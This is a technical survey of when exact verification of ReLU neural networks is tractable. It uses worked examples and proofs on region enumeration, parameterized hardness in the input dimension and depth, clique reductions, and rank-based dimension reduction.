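# When exact neural network verification is tractable: structural parameters and their size in trained networks

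## What is being verified, and what a small parameter would buy

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that aims to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing an image classifier on a million pictures only shows what it does on those pictures, while a verification result also covers the infinitely many pictures in between. The requirement must be stated mathematically, which rules out the most natural one, that the classifier label every picture correctly, because nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) list several requirements that can be stated this way. A classifier is robust if small changes to an image don't change its label. A loan model is fair, in one narrow sense, if two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity get the same decision.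 A small network can safely replace a large one if both give the same label on every input that matters.

In the worst case, every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A particular network may be much easier to verify. One way to exploit this is to find a quantity that is small in that network, such as the number of inputs, and an algorithm that becomes prohibitively slow only when that quantity is large.

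### A network small enough to check by hand

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant called the bias, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The output layer takes weighted sums without applying the ReLU. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) defines an ℓ-layer network as one with ℓ − 1 hidden layers and one output layer. The number of inputs is d, and the width n is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer.

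Bollig gives an example with d = 2, n = 3 and ℓ = 2. The hidden neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, −x₂),

and the output is y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Since h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is simply the larger of the two inputs.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of allowed outputs, and the question is whether every allowed input gives an allowed output. Linear inequalities usually describe both sets. Requirements that compare two inputs, such as fairness, fit the same form if one places two copies of the network side by side, which at most doubles the number of inputs and neurons.

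Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 2, x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and the output must not exceed 3. This property clearly holds for a network that returns the larger input, but a verifier is given only the weights. Bounding each neuron separately takes little computation. Here h₁ is at most 1, h₂ is at most 3 and h₃ is 0, so the output is at most 4, which neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ = 1, while h₂ reaches 3 only when x₂ = 3.

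Splitting the problem into cases does prove the property. On the allowed inputs x₂ is positive, so h₂ always passes its sum through and h₃ always outputs 0. Such neurons are called stable. Only h₁ is unstable, meaning that its weighted sum is negative for some allowed inputs and positive for others. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ < x₂, then y = x₂, which is at most 3. If the output limit were 2.5, the second case would produce a counterexample, the input (0, 3), with output 3. Given enough time, a complete verifier always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. The neuron-by-neuron bound never proves anything false, but it is not complete because it leaves some true properties undecided.

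The two cases in this argument correspond to linear regions, which are sets of inputs on which every ReLU keeps the same phase (passing its sum through, or outputting 0). Within a linear region, the whole network is a single affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = 0 divide the plane into four linear regions, and the rectangle of allowed inputs overlaps two of them.

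Published region counts depend on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Their example network with six hidden neurons has from three to seven regions under these definitions. Similarly, the max network has four regions when counted by the phases of its neurons, but the function it computes has only two affine pieces. A verifier that works through cases splits them by phase, so the larger count is more relevant to its running time.

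### Why the general problem is hard

A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, as with (0, 3), which breaks the limit of 2.5. To serve as a certificate that the problem is in NP, it must also be short, but inputs are real numbers and could have very many digits. In the first published proof, Katz and colleagues claimed that the problem is NP-complete without bounding this length, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. Using the phase of each ReLU as the certificate instead repairs the proof. Once all the phases are known, the network is affine, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, a type of problem with linear constraints that computers solve in polynomial time. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients also has a solution of polynomial length, so whenever a counterexample exists, a short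 one does too.

No known form of certificate for a safe answer is always short. The proof above had to cover both regions. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k combinations of phases, so a proof that goes through them one at a time can grow exponentially with k. Many safe queries have much shorter proofs, and sometimes a crude bound on each neuron is enough. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. If every safe query had a short proof, NP and coNP would be equal, which few complexity theorists expect. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Equivalently, deciding whether all allowed inputs are safe is coNP-complete.

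The hardness half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause of a Boolean formula, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with v variables and m clauses into a network with a single hidden layer of 2v + m ReLUs. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs per variable compute |x − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1. One ReLU per clause computes a penalty, which for the clause above is max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c). This equals 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. The output is the sum of the |x − ½| terms minus all the penalties.

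That output is at most v/2, and it equals v/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and no clause incurs a penalty. So if the property to verify is that the output stays below v/2, any counterexample is a satisfying assignment. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every other problem in NP.

Simplifying the network in obvious ways does not remove the difficulty. The construction above has only one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove hardness for two-layer networks with one output on every input set that contains an open set, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer rather than from the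 choice of allowed inputs.

### What parameterized complexity adds

These results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks constructed to encode logical formulas rather than trained networks. We would like to know which feature makes the constructed networks hard to verify, and whether trained networks have it too. Parameterized complexity, a branch of computer science, addresses such questions by measuring running time in terms of both the size N of the instance, here the number of bits needed to write down the network and the query, and a parameter p that captures some aspect of the instance's structure.

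A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(p) times a polynomial in N whose degree does not depend on p, such as 2^p·N. The function f can grow very fast. A problem is in the larger class XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed value of p, where the degree may rise with p, as in N^p.

At p = 10 and N = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^p·N steps needs about a million steps, while one that takes N^p steps needs 10^30. A machine that performs a billion steps per second would finish the first in about a millisecond and the second in roughly 30 trillion years. An FPT algorithm can still be slow, though. At p = 60, 2^p·N is about 10^21 steps, which would take the same machine more than 30,000 years.

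A problem is unlikely to have an FPT algorithm if it is hard for a class in the W-hierarchy, a sequence of classes W[1], W[2] and so on that lies between FPT and XP. Roughly, W[t] contains the problems that reduce to finding an input with exactly p ones that satisfies a Boolean circuit of bounded depth, where no path through the circuit meets more than t gates with three or more incoming wires. A W[t]-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in W[t], so an FPT algorithm for it would put all of W[t] in FPT, and most researchers believe that the classes are all different. The standard example of a W[1]-hard problem is Clique, which is to find p vertices in a graph that all have edges to one another.

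A problem is para-NP-hard if it remains NP-hard when the parameter is a fixed constant. Unless P = NP, such a problem does not even have an XP algorithm, so a small value of that parameter alone does not make it tractable.

Width, for example, is one of the first numbers anyone would check in a network, but a small width does not make verification easy. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete even for networks with four neurons per hidden layer and a single input between 0 and 1. The proof uses depth to make up for the missing width. It encodes a choice of v truth values as one real number, with a base-4 digit of 1 for each "true" and 3 for each "false", and successive layers read off the digits and check the clauses. The input can be any real number between 0 and 1, but only 2^v of them are valid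 codes, so the network also includes a repeating subnetwork, two neurons wide, whose output is zero only close to the valid codes.

The problem is solvable in polynomial time at width 1, and widths 2 and 3 are open for arbitrary inputs in that interval. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also proves NP-completeness for width 4, with convex sets of inputs and outputs, by unrolling a narrow network that simulates a computing machine step by step. The networks that Bournez and colleagues construct have only one input, so a low input dimension is not enough by itself either, and the depth must also be limited.

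The field relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for lower bounds on running time, which hardness classes do not give. ETH is the unproved assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on v variables in 2^o(v) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than v. It is stronger than P ≠ NP and implies that FPT and W[1] differ. It also implies, for example, that no algorithm finds a clique of p vertices in an N-vertex graph in f(p)·N^o(p) time, so trying every set of p vertices is close to optimal.

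### Four parameters and three questions

Four quantities are natural candidates for the parameter in ReLU verification. One is the input dimension d, the number of values that go into the network. A network with few inputs and few layers can have only a limited number of linear regions, and a verifier can try to visit them all.

Unstable neurons are the ReLUs that a verifier has not proved stable on the allowed inputs. Each one leaves two cases to check, so with k unstable neurons the verifier can answer the query by solving at most 2^k linear programs.

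Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. When it is small, an algorithm can solve some problems piece by piece. Here it is measured on the interaction graph, which has a vertex for every input and every neuron. Each neuron and all its direct inputs are connected to one another by edges.

Sparsity refers to the number of nonzero weights, either in the whole network or entering a single neuron (its fan-in). It already looks like the weakest of the four parameters, because Sälzer and Lange proved NP-hardness for networks whose neurons all have fan-in at most two.

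The table gives the four values for the max network, with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3.

| Parameter | What determines it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | Architecture | 2 |
| Unstable neurons | Weights, query and the method used to bound the neurons | 1 |
| Treewidth | Architecture, and which weights are zero | 3 |
| Sparsity | Architecture, and which weights are zero | 7 of 9 weights nonzero; fan-in at most 3 |

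(The treewidth is at least 3 because the output and the three hidden neurons all have edges to one another, and four such vertices force that value. The rest of the graph does not raise it.)

The designer of a network knows its input dimension before training starts. A query can lower the effective dimension by holding some inputs constant, but it cannot raise it. The architecture limits how large the treewidth and sparsity parameters can be, and pruning, which sets weights to zero during or after training, can reduce their values. Those values are then the same for every query on that network. The number of unstable neurons, however, depends on the query. In the example, letting x₂ range from −1 to 3 instead of from 1 to 3 makes all three hidden neurons unstable without changing any weights. The same classifier can therefore be easy to verify around one image and hard around another, and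 a single value of k for a network means little without the queries used to measure it.

Whether any of these quantities makes exact verification feasible for a given trained network comes down to three questions:

1. Is there an algorithm that is fast when the parameter is small?
2. Can one measure the parameter cheaply?
3. Is the parameter small in trained networks?

Width alone fails on the first question, and the number of linear regions is a problem on the second because the regions are hard to count. A query with few regions is easy once the regions are listed, but Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than one region.

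Theorems cannot answer the third question, so it requires measurements of real networks. Whether a parameter value is small enough also depends on the running time that goes with it. Twenty unstable neurons mean at most about a million linear programs, which is a lot of work but feasible if each one is small. If the running time is N^p, where p is the parameter, then N = 1,000 and p = 5 already mean 10^15 steps.

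## Input dimension: enumerating the linear regions

The proof for the max network consisted of finding the largest output in each of the two linear regions that the allowed rectangle overlaps. A verifier can treat any ReLU network the same way if it can list the regions and there aren't too many. The number of regions depends on the width n, the input dimension d and the number of layers ℓ. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues write the method out as an algorithm and bound its running time. They also prove that, under ETH, the worst-case running time of every other exact method depends on d in a similar way.

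### Splitting the input space layer by layer

In the first hidden layer, each neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of the inputs. The inputs for which the sum is 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. The neuron is active on one side of the hyperplane, where it outputs the sum, and inactive on the other, where it outputs 0. The hyperplanes of all the neurons in the layer divide the input space into regions, and within each region every neuron in the layer stays either active or inactive.

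For each region the algorithm stores a list of inequalities that describes it, together with the affine map from the inputs to the weighted sums of the next layer. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a single region, the whole input space. It has no inequalities, and its affine map consists of the first layer's weights and biases.
2. In each stored region, find the hyperplanes on which the current layer's weighted sums are 0, and list the cells into which they cut the space. Each cell corresponds to one set of active neurons.
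3. For each cell, add one inequality per neuron to the region's list: the sum is at least 0 if the neuron is active and at most 0 otherwise. Solve a linear program to check that the inequalities still describe a set of full dimension d, and drop the cell if they don't.
4. Compute the affine map for the new region by setting the rows of the inactive neurons to zero, multiplying by the next layer's weights and adding its biases.
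5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining hidden layer.

A second-layer neuron generally has a different weighted sum, and therefore a different hyperplane, in each region of the first layer, so step 2 has to treat the regions one at a time.

When the enumeration ends, the network's output on each region is a known affine function of the inputs. To check a requirement v·y ≤ u on the output y, the verifier solves one more linear program per region, maximising v·y over the allowed inputs in that region. If no maximum exceeds u, the requirement holds. Otherwise, an input that attains a maximum above u is a counterexample. A query with several output inequalities requires solving one such program per region for each inequality.

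On the max network the algorithm stops after one hidden layer with four regions.

| Active neurons | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ |
| h₂ | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ |
| h₁, h₃ | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ |
| h₃ | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₂ |

With x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3, the last two regions contain no allowed inputs. The linear programs for the first two return 2 and 3, the same values as in the hand proof.

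Three neurons have eight combinations of phases, and only four of them occur here. With 50 neurons there are about 10^15 combinations, too many for a verifier to try them all. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) instead uses a method by Avis and Fukuda that moves from one region to its neighbours across the hyperplanes and solves linear programs to find out which neighbours exist. The work is proportional to the number of regions that occur, times a polynomial.

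### How many regions there can be

In the plane, the nth line crosses the n − 1 earlier lines in at most n − 1 points. These points divide it into at most n pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The nth line therefore adds at most n regions, and n lines produce at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 regions in total. In d dimensions the limit is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed d this sum grows like n^d/d!.

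The second hidden layer adds at most n hyperplanes in each region of the first, which divide that region into O(n^d) pieces. These bounds multiply across layers, so ℓ − 1 hidden layers produce O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) regions. Each region takes polynomial time to check, because its linear programs have only d variables and at most n inequalities per hidden layer, plus those of the query. The total running time is n^((ℓ−1)d)·poly(N), where N is the size of the network and the query in bits.

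With n = 50 and d = 2, a network with one hidden layer has at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 regions, while the cruder expression n^d gives 2,500. With two hidden layers, there are at most 1,276², or about 1.6 million, while the cruder expression gives 50⁴ = 6.25 million. Solving one linear program for each of the 1.6 million regions takes 27 minutes at one millisecond per program. The same 100 neurons have about 10^30 phase combinations.

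These figures rise steeply with d. The next table gives the limit on the number of regions for a width of 50.

| Input dimension | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 2.4 million | 5.6 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^20 |

When d reaches n, the sum for one layer equals 2^n, and the bound is no better than trying every combination of phases.

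For a fixed number of layers, this puts verification in XP with respect to d, but it does not show that the problem is FPT, because d appears in the exponent of n. Doubling the width of a network with two hidden layers multiplies the bound by 16 when d = 2 and by about a million when d = 10.

### The open problem of 2025

Froese and colleagues' 2024 paper on injectivity and surjectivity left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this, even for one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Skutella then posed the question at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), in *Open Problem: Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Zonotope Problems*.

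Zonotopes come in through two-layer networks without biases. A zonotope is the set of points that one can reach by adding up one point from each of several line segments that start at the origin. The output max(0, w·x) of a neuron is the largest value of y·x for any y on the segment from 0 to w. A sum of such neurons is therefore the largest value of y·x over a whole zonotope. If Z⁺ is the zonotope of the neurons with a positive output weight, and Z⁻ that of the neurons with a negative one, then the network has a positive output somewhere exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. For example, the network

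max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)

has the diagonal of the unit square as Z⁺ and the square itself as Z⁻. The diagonal lies inside the square, so the output is never positive.

Part of the open problem was whether zonotope containment is FPT in the dimension. By this correspondence, that is equivalent to whether one can verify in FPT time that a two-layer network's output is never positive. Froese and colleagues proved that neither problem is FPT unless FPT = W[1].

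### A clique problem inside a two-layer network

The proof starts from Multicolored Clique. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours (k now counts colours, not unstable neurons), the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. Like Clique, this problem is W[1]-hard in k and has the same lower bound under ETH.

Each node is labelled with a whole number. The network has one input for each colour, and the value of that input is meant to select a node of that colour by its label. A single hidden layer then checks the selection using two kinds of terms.

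For each colour there is a function of that colour's input with a narrow spike at each label. It has the value 1 at the label itself and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. Three neurons produce a spike at the label a:

8·max(0, x − a + 1/8) − 16·max(0, x − a) + 8·max(0, x − a − 1/8).

The paper calls these penalty functions, since an input that isn't close to any label of its colour forfeits a point.

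For each pair of colours, a second function rewards edges. It depends on the sum of the two inputs and has a spike of height 1 wherever that sum equals the sum of the labels at the two ends of an edge. Each spike also takes three neurons and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4. The network outputs the total of all the terms.

A function of the sum can recognise an edge only if no other pair of nodes has the same sum. The labels 1 and 2 for red nodes and 3 and 4 for green nodes would fail, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Froese and colleagues therefore take the labels from a Sidon set, a set of positive integers whose pairwise sums are all different. A greedy construction gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and so on, and the nth member grows no faster than n³, so the labels stay small.

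With k colours there are k penalty functions and k(k−1)/2 edge functions. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most k + k(k−1)/2. A clique attains this maximum because its labels make every term equal 1.

Conversely, suppose that the output exceeds k + k(k−1)/2 − 1 for some choice of inputs. Then no term is 0, so each input lies within 1/8 of the label of some node of its colour, which determines the selected node. The sum of any two inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum of the two labels. Because different sums are at least 1 apart, the edge function for that pair can be positive only if an edge joins the two selected nodes. The selected nodes therefore form a clique. If the graph has no such clique, the output never exceeds k + k(k−1)/2 − 1, even at inputs that correspond to no node.

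For example, suppose a three-coloured graph has red nodes 1 and 2, green nodes 4 and 8, and one blue node, 13, with edges 1–4, 2–8, 1–13, 4–13 and 8–13. The network has three inputs and 30 hidden neurons, three for each node and each edge. Nodes 1, 4 and 13 form a clique, so the maximum is 3 + 3 = 6. Without the edge 4–13, there is no three-node clique and the maximum falls to 5.

| Inputs (red, green, blue) | Penalty functions | Output with edge 4–13 | Output without it |
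|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 13) | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| (2, 8, 13) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| (1.5, 8.5, 12.5) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The inputs in the last row are chosen to get the edge points without using labels. Their pairwise sums are 10, 14 and 21, which all belong to edges, so the edge functions give the full 3 points. But none of the three inputs is close to a label, so the penalty functions contribute nothing.

Adding a bias of −5 to the output turns this into a verification query, because the output is then positive somewhere exactly when the graph has a clique. A verifier that ran in f(d)·poly(N) time would therefore solve Multicolored Clique in f(k)·poly time, which would imply W[1] = FPT. The 3-SAT reduction of Sälzer and Lange could not show this because its input dimension grows with the formula, whereas the dimension here depends only on the number of colours.

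The lower bound on running time carries over in the same way. Under ETH, no algorithm decides two-layer queries in f(d)·N^(o(d)) time for any function f. Enumeration takes about n^d steps, so if ETH holds, no algorithm can reduce the exponent by more than a constant factor.

Approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is no easier, because the maximum is positive in one case and at most 0 in the other, so such an estimate would tell the two cases apart. Each neuron in this construction also has at most two incoming weights, a restriction covered in the section on sparsity.

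Froese and colleagues still have to remove the biases to reach zonotopes. They add an input y, then replace each hidden-layer bias b with b·y and the output bias b with b·|y|. The new network agrees with the old one at y = 1. It also takes the same value at (−x, −1) as at (x, 1), because the coefficients 8, −16 and 8 of each spike sum to zero, as do those of the edge spikes. Without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so the values at y = 1 and y = −1 determine the output's sign at every other nonzero y. At y = 0 the spikes cancel and the output is 0. The dimension rises only from k to k + 1, which proves that zonotope containment is hard. Deciding surjectivity (whether every real number occurs as an output) is W[1]-hard in d by the same network.

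### More layers, and a single input

With ℓ layers, deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, so each further layer makes the problem hard for a higher class. For three or more layers, the proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether setting exactly k variables to true can satisfy a logical formula with alternating levels of ANDs and ORs. The network again has k inputs, and an input of i means that variable i is true.

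Spikes in the first hidden layer detect integer inputs, and each later layer evaluates one level of the formula. If T is the sum of m incoming values between 0 and 1, then max(0, T) − max(0, T − 1) acts as an OR and max(0, T − m + 1) − max(0, T − m) acts as an AND. The number of alternations in the formula determines its class in the W-hierarchy, so adding a hidden layer extends the construction to the next class. For W[3], W[5] and so on, the formulas contain only negated variables, and the network needs extra terms to ensure that the k inputs represent k different variables.

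If the depth is unbounded, verification is NP-hard even with one input. The reduction packs the numbers of k variables into a single input as digits. Suppose there are ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and the input is 472. The first hidden layer counts how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the input reaches, which gives the digit 4. The network then subtracts 400, the next layer counts the multiples of 10, which gives 7, and a third layer gives 2. Two neurons per threshold approximate the step from 0 to 1. The digits 4, 7 and 2 are then the inputs to a network for the formula. An input that isn't a whole number may produce values that are not digits, but the reduction still works because the formula network can have a positive output only if the formula has a solution of the required kind.

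Verification is therefore para-NP-hard in the input dimension d when depth is unbounded. Bournez and colleagues had already shown this with one-input networks of constant width. The number of layers in the digit construction is k plus a constant, so the construction also gives a hardness result for depth. With d = 1, verification is W[t]-hard in the number of layers ℓ for every t, and under ETH it cannot be solved in time f(ℓ)·N^o(ℓ).

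Under ETH, no algorithm runs in f(ℓ, d)·N^o((ℓ+d)²) time, so the quadratic growth of the exponent is unavoidable. Froese and colleagues show this by spreading the k digits over about √k inputs and about √k layers. Their bound rules out an exponent that grows like ℓ + d instead of the product (ℓ−1)d. With ten layers and ten inputs, such an exponent would be 20 instead of 90.

These lower bounds still allow improvements that would matter in practice. Froese and colleagues ask whether n^(cd) is possible for some c below 1. Their results do not rule out halving the exponent, which at n = 50 and d = 10 would reduce about 10^17 steps to about 3 × 10^8.

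It is also unknown whether the ℓ-layer problem belongs to W[ℓ−1], which would make it complete for that class. The two-layer problem is only known to be in W[P], which contains the whole W-hierarchy. If the classes of the W-hierarchy differ, completeness would imply that no FPT-time procedure can convert every ℓ-layer network into an equivalent network with one fewer layer.

### Questions that low dimension does make easy

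Some questions about a network can be answered without n^d time. One is whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Injectivity matters when someone wants to invert a network, for instance in generative models. Froese and colleagues showed in the 2024 paper that one can decide this in (d+1)^d·poly(N) time, so the problem is FPT in d.

Puthawala and colleagues (2022) showed that a ReLU layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the weight vectors of the active neurons span all d dimensions. If they don't, the input can move in some direction without changing the output. The algorithm uses this criterion to search for a defective region without listing all the regions. It builds a set of neurons assumed to be active and sets aside those whose weight vectors add no new direction. A linear program then checks whether all the other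 neurons can be inactive at once. If they can, the search has found a defective region. If they can't, then at every point still in question, at least one of them is active. Helly's theorem, a classical result on convex sets, implies that this is already true of some d + 1 of these neurons. The algorithm finds them in polynomial time and tries assuming each one is active in turn. Every choice adds a new direction, so the search is at most d levels deep.

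For d = 5, this approach creates at most 6^5 = 7,776 branches at any width, while a layer of 50 neurons can have 2.4 million regions. For d = 10, the bound is 11^10, about 2.6 × 10^10, which exceeds the maximum number of regions at width 50. The approach can still reduce the work for wide layers, because a layer of 1,000 neurons can have more than 10^23 regions.

In the terms used here, a single ReLU layer is a two-layer network whose output layer passes the hidden values on unchanged. The 2026 paper credits the result to two-layer networks in general, but the theorem covers only the ReLU layer, and the 2024 paper lists the case with an arbitrary output layer as open. From three layers on the FPT result fails. Froese and colleagues take a network f from their hardness proof, add an input t and output x together with

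t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) is positive for some x, the expression equals −f(x) at both t = f(x) and t = −f(x), so the new network isn't injective. If f(x) is never positive, the expression always increases with t, and the network is injective. So deciding injectivity is at least as hard as deciding whether f is ever positive, which is W[1]-hard for a two-layer f. The added ReLUs make the new network one layer deeper than f.

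Another exception concerns Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant L of a network with one output is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that causes it. If the output is m above the decision threshold, no input change smaller than m/L can push it below. L depends on the distance measure used for inputs. Computing L exactly is NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d for two-layer networks under every L_p distance with p > 0, including L_∞. For networks with three or more layers, approximating L within any factor is also NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d.

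The exact problem becomes easier for input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative and the output is a convex function of the input. The gradients of such a network on its regions are the corners of a polytope. Hertrich and Loho (2024) showed that a polynomial number of inequalities can describe this polytope with the help of extra variables, so linear programs can search all the gradients without a list of regions. For the L₁ distance, which adds up the changes in all the inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute entry in any gradient, and finding it takes 2d linear programs, one for each entry and sign. For the L_∞ distance, which takes the largest change in any single input, the constant is the largest sum of absolute entries in any gradient. Finding it takes 2^d programs, one for each combination of signs, or about a million at d = 20.

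This doesn't extend to the distances in between. Froese and colleagues cite several 2026 papers proving that maximising the corresponding norms over zonotopes is W[1]-hard in d. This maximisation is the Lipschitz problem for two-layer input-convex networks. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved hardness for Euclidean distance, and two other groups proved it for every rational p above 1. The problem can still be approximated for these two-layer networks when d is small. A sampling algorithm by Shenmaier (2018) comes within a factor of 1 − ε, with constant probability, in (1 + 2/ε)^d·poly time.

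Ferlez and Shoukry proved that full verification queries can be answered in time polynomial in the number of neurons for two architectures, when everything else about the query is fixed, including the input dimension d. One is the shallow network, with a single hidden layer of n neurons, which their algorithm verifies in about n^(d+2)/d! times the time needed to solve a linear program. This algorithm also enumerates regions, and its running time has the same exponential dependence on d.

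The other architecture is the two-level lattice network, which computes N affine functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The inputs on which two of the affine functions are equal form a hyperplane, and the N(N−1)/2 hyperplanes, one for each pair, divide the input space into regions. Within each region the order of the N functions never changes, so the same function determines the output throughout. The max network, which computes the larger of x₁ and x₂, needs only the line x₁ = x₂ in lattice form, and so has two regions instead of four.

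For a lattice network with one output, the running time is about M·N^(2d+3)/d! times that of a linear program. The exponent still grows with d, but lattice networks avoid its growth with the depth ℓ, even though computing minima and maxima of many numbers with ReLUs takes several layers.

Every ReLU network has an equivalent lattice network, but converting a deep network to that form does not make verification tractable in general. Ferlez and Shoukry explain that some deep networks have exponentially many distinct affine pieces in the number of neurons, and the lattice form has to contain each of them explicitly. The polynomial bound then applies to a lattice network that is already exponentially large.

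They also tested an implementation on randomly generated lattice networks with two inputs, one output and N = M between 8 and 64, with 20 networks of each size. At N = 64 there are 2,016 hyperplanes and at most about two million regions. The time to enumerate the regions grew almost exactly in proportion to their number. In a further test, the networks controlled a simulated system, and the verifier had to decide whether the system's state would stay within a given set. All these properties were false, and the program usually found a counterexample early, so the short running times in that test are weak evidence of how long a proof would take. None of the networks was trained, and because d was fixed at 2, the experiments could not measure how running time grows with the input dimension.

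## Measuring input dimension and region counts in trained networks

The d in the enumeration bound n^((ℓ−1)d) can be smaller than the number of inputs the network accepts, because a query may hold most inputs constant and the first layer may combine the rest into fewer quantities.

The input dimension that matters is the rank r of the first-layer weight matrix, keeping only the columns for inputs that vary, meaning their lower and upper limits in the query differ. The other inputs are constants, so they only add a fixed amount to each first-layer bias. In the max network, holding x₂ at 1 leaves one varying input, and the three weighted sums become x₁ − 1, 1 and −1. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows in the remaining matrix, and it can't exceed the number of varying inputs or the number of first-layer neurons. If equations tie some of the varying inputs together, r is instead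 the rank of the first-layer matrix after all the varying inputs are written in terms of free variables.

### Why the rank is enough

Let W be the remaining matrix, with m columns, and let b be the adjusted biases. If W has rank r, then W = AB for some matrix B with r rows and some matrix A with r columns. For example, the rows of B can be any r linearly independent rows of W. Set z = Bx. The first layer's weighted sums are then

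Wx + b = A(Bx) + b = Az + b,

so the output depends on x only through the r numbers in z. Using A as the first-layer weights gives a network g with r inputs and f(x) = g(Bx). If X is the set of allowed inputs for f, let g have the allowed inputs BX, the set of all Bx with x in X. Every counterexample x for f gives a counterexample Bx for g. Conversely, every point in BX comes from some x in X, so a counterexample for g also gives one for f.

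The input constraints become more complicated. Suppose that three inputs range from 0 to 1 and that the first-layer neurons compute x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃. The third expression is the first minus the second, so the rank is 2, and the inputs can be replaced by z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ + x₃. The cube of allowed inputs becomes a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). A verifier that let z₁ and z₂ range freely between 0 and 2 would include the point (2, 0), which no allowed input produces, and might report a counterexample that doesn't exist.

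In general, a box of inputs maps to a zonotope, because each input contributes one line segment. With 784 inputs and r = 10, the zonotope can have about 6 × 10^20 faces, too many to write down as inequalities. The verifier can avoid this by enumerating the regions in the r-dimensional space of z while keeping the original inputs x, with their upper and lower bounds, as variables in each linear program. The programs are larger but still polynomial in size, and the total time is n^((ℓ−1)r)·poly(N).

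If a later layer or the output requirement also uses the inputs directly, the values it uses must be added to W as extra rows before the rank is computed. This can happen in residual networks, where some connections skip layers.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) applies the same idea to every layer to tighten the upper bound on the number of regions. Within one region, the outputs of a layer vary in at most as many dimensions as the layer has active neurons. With five inputs, a second layer of 50 neurons could cut a region into up to 2.4 million pieces. If only three first-layer neurons are active in that region, the limit falls to 20,876.

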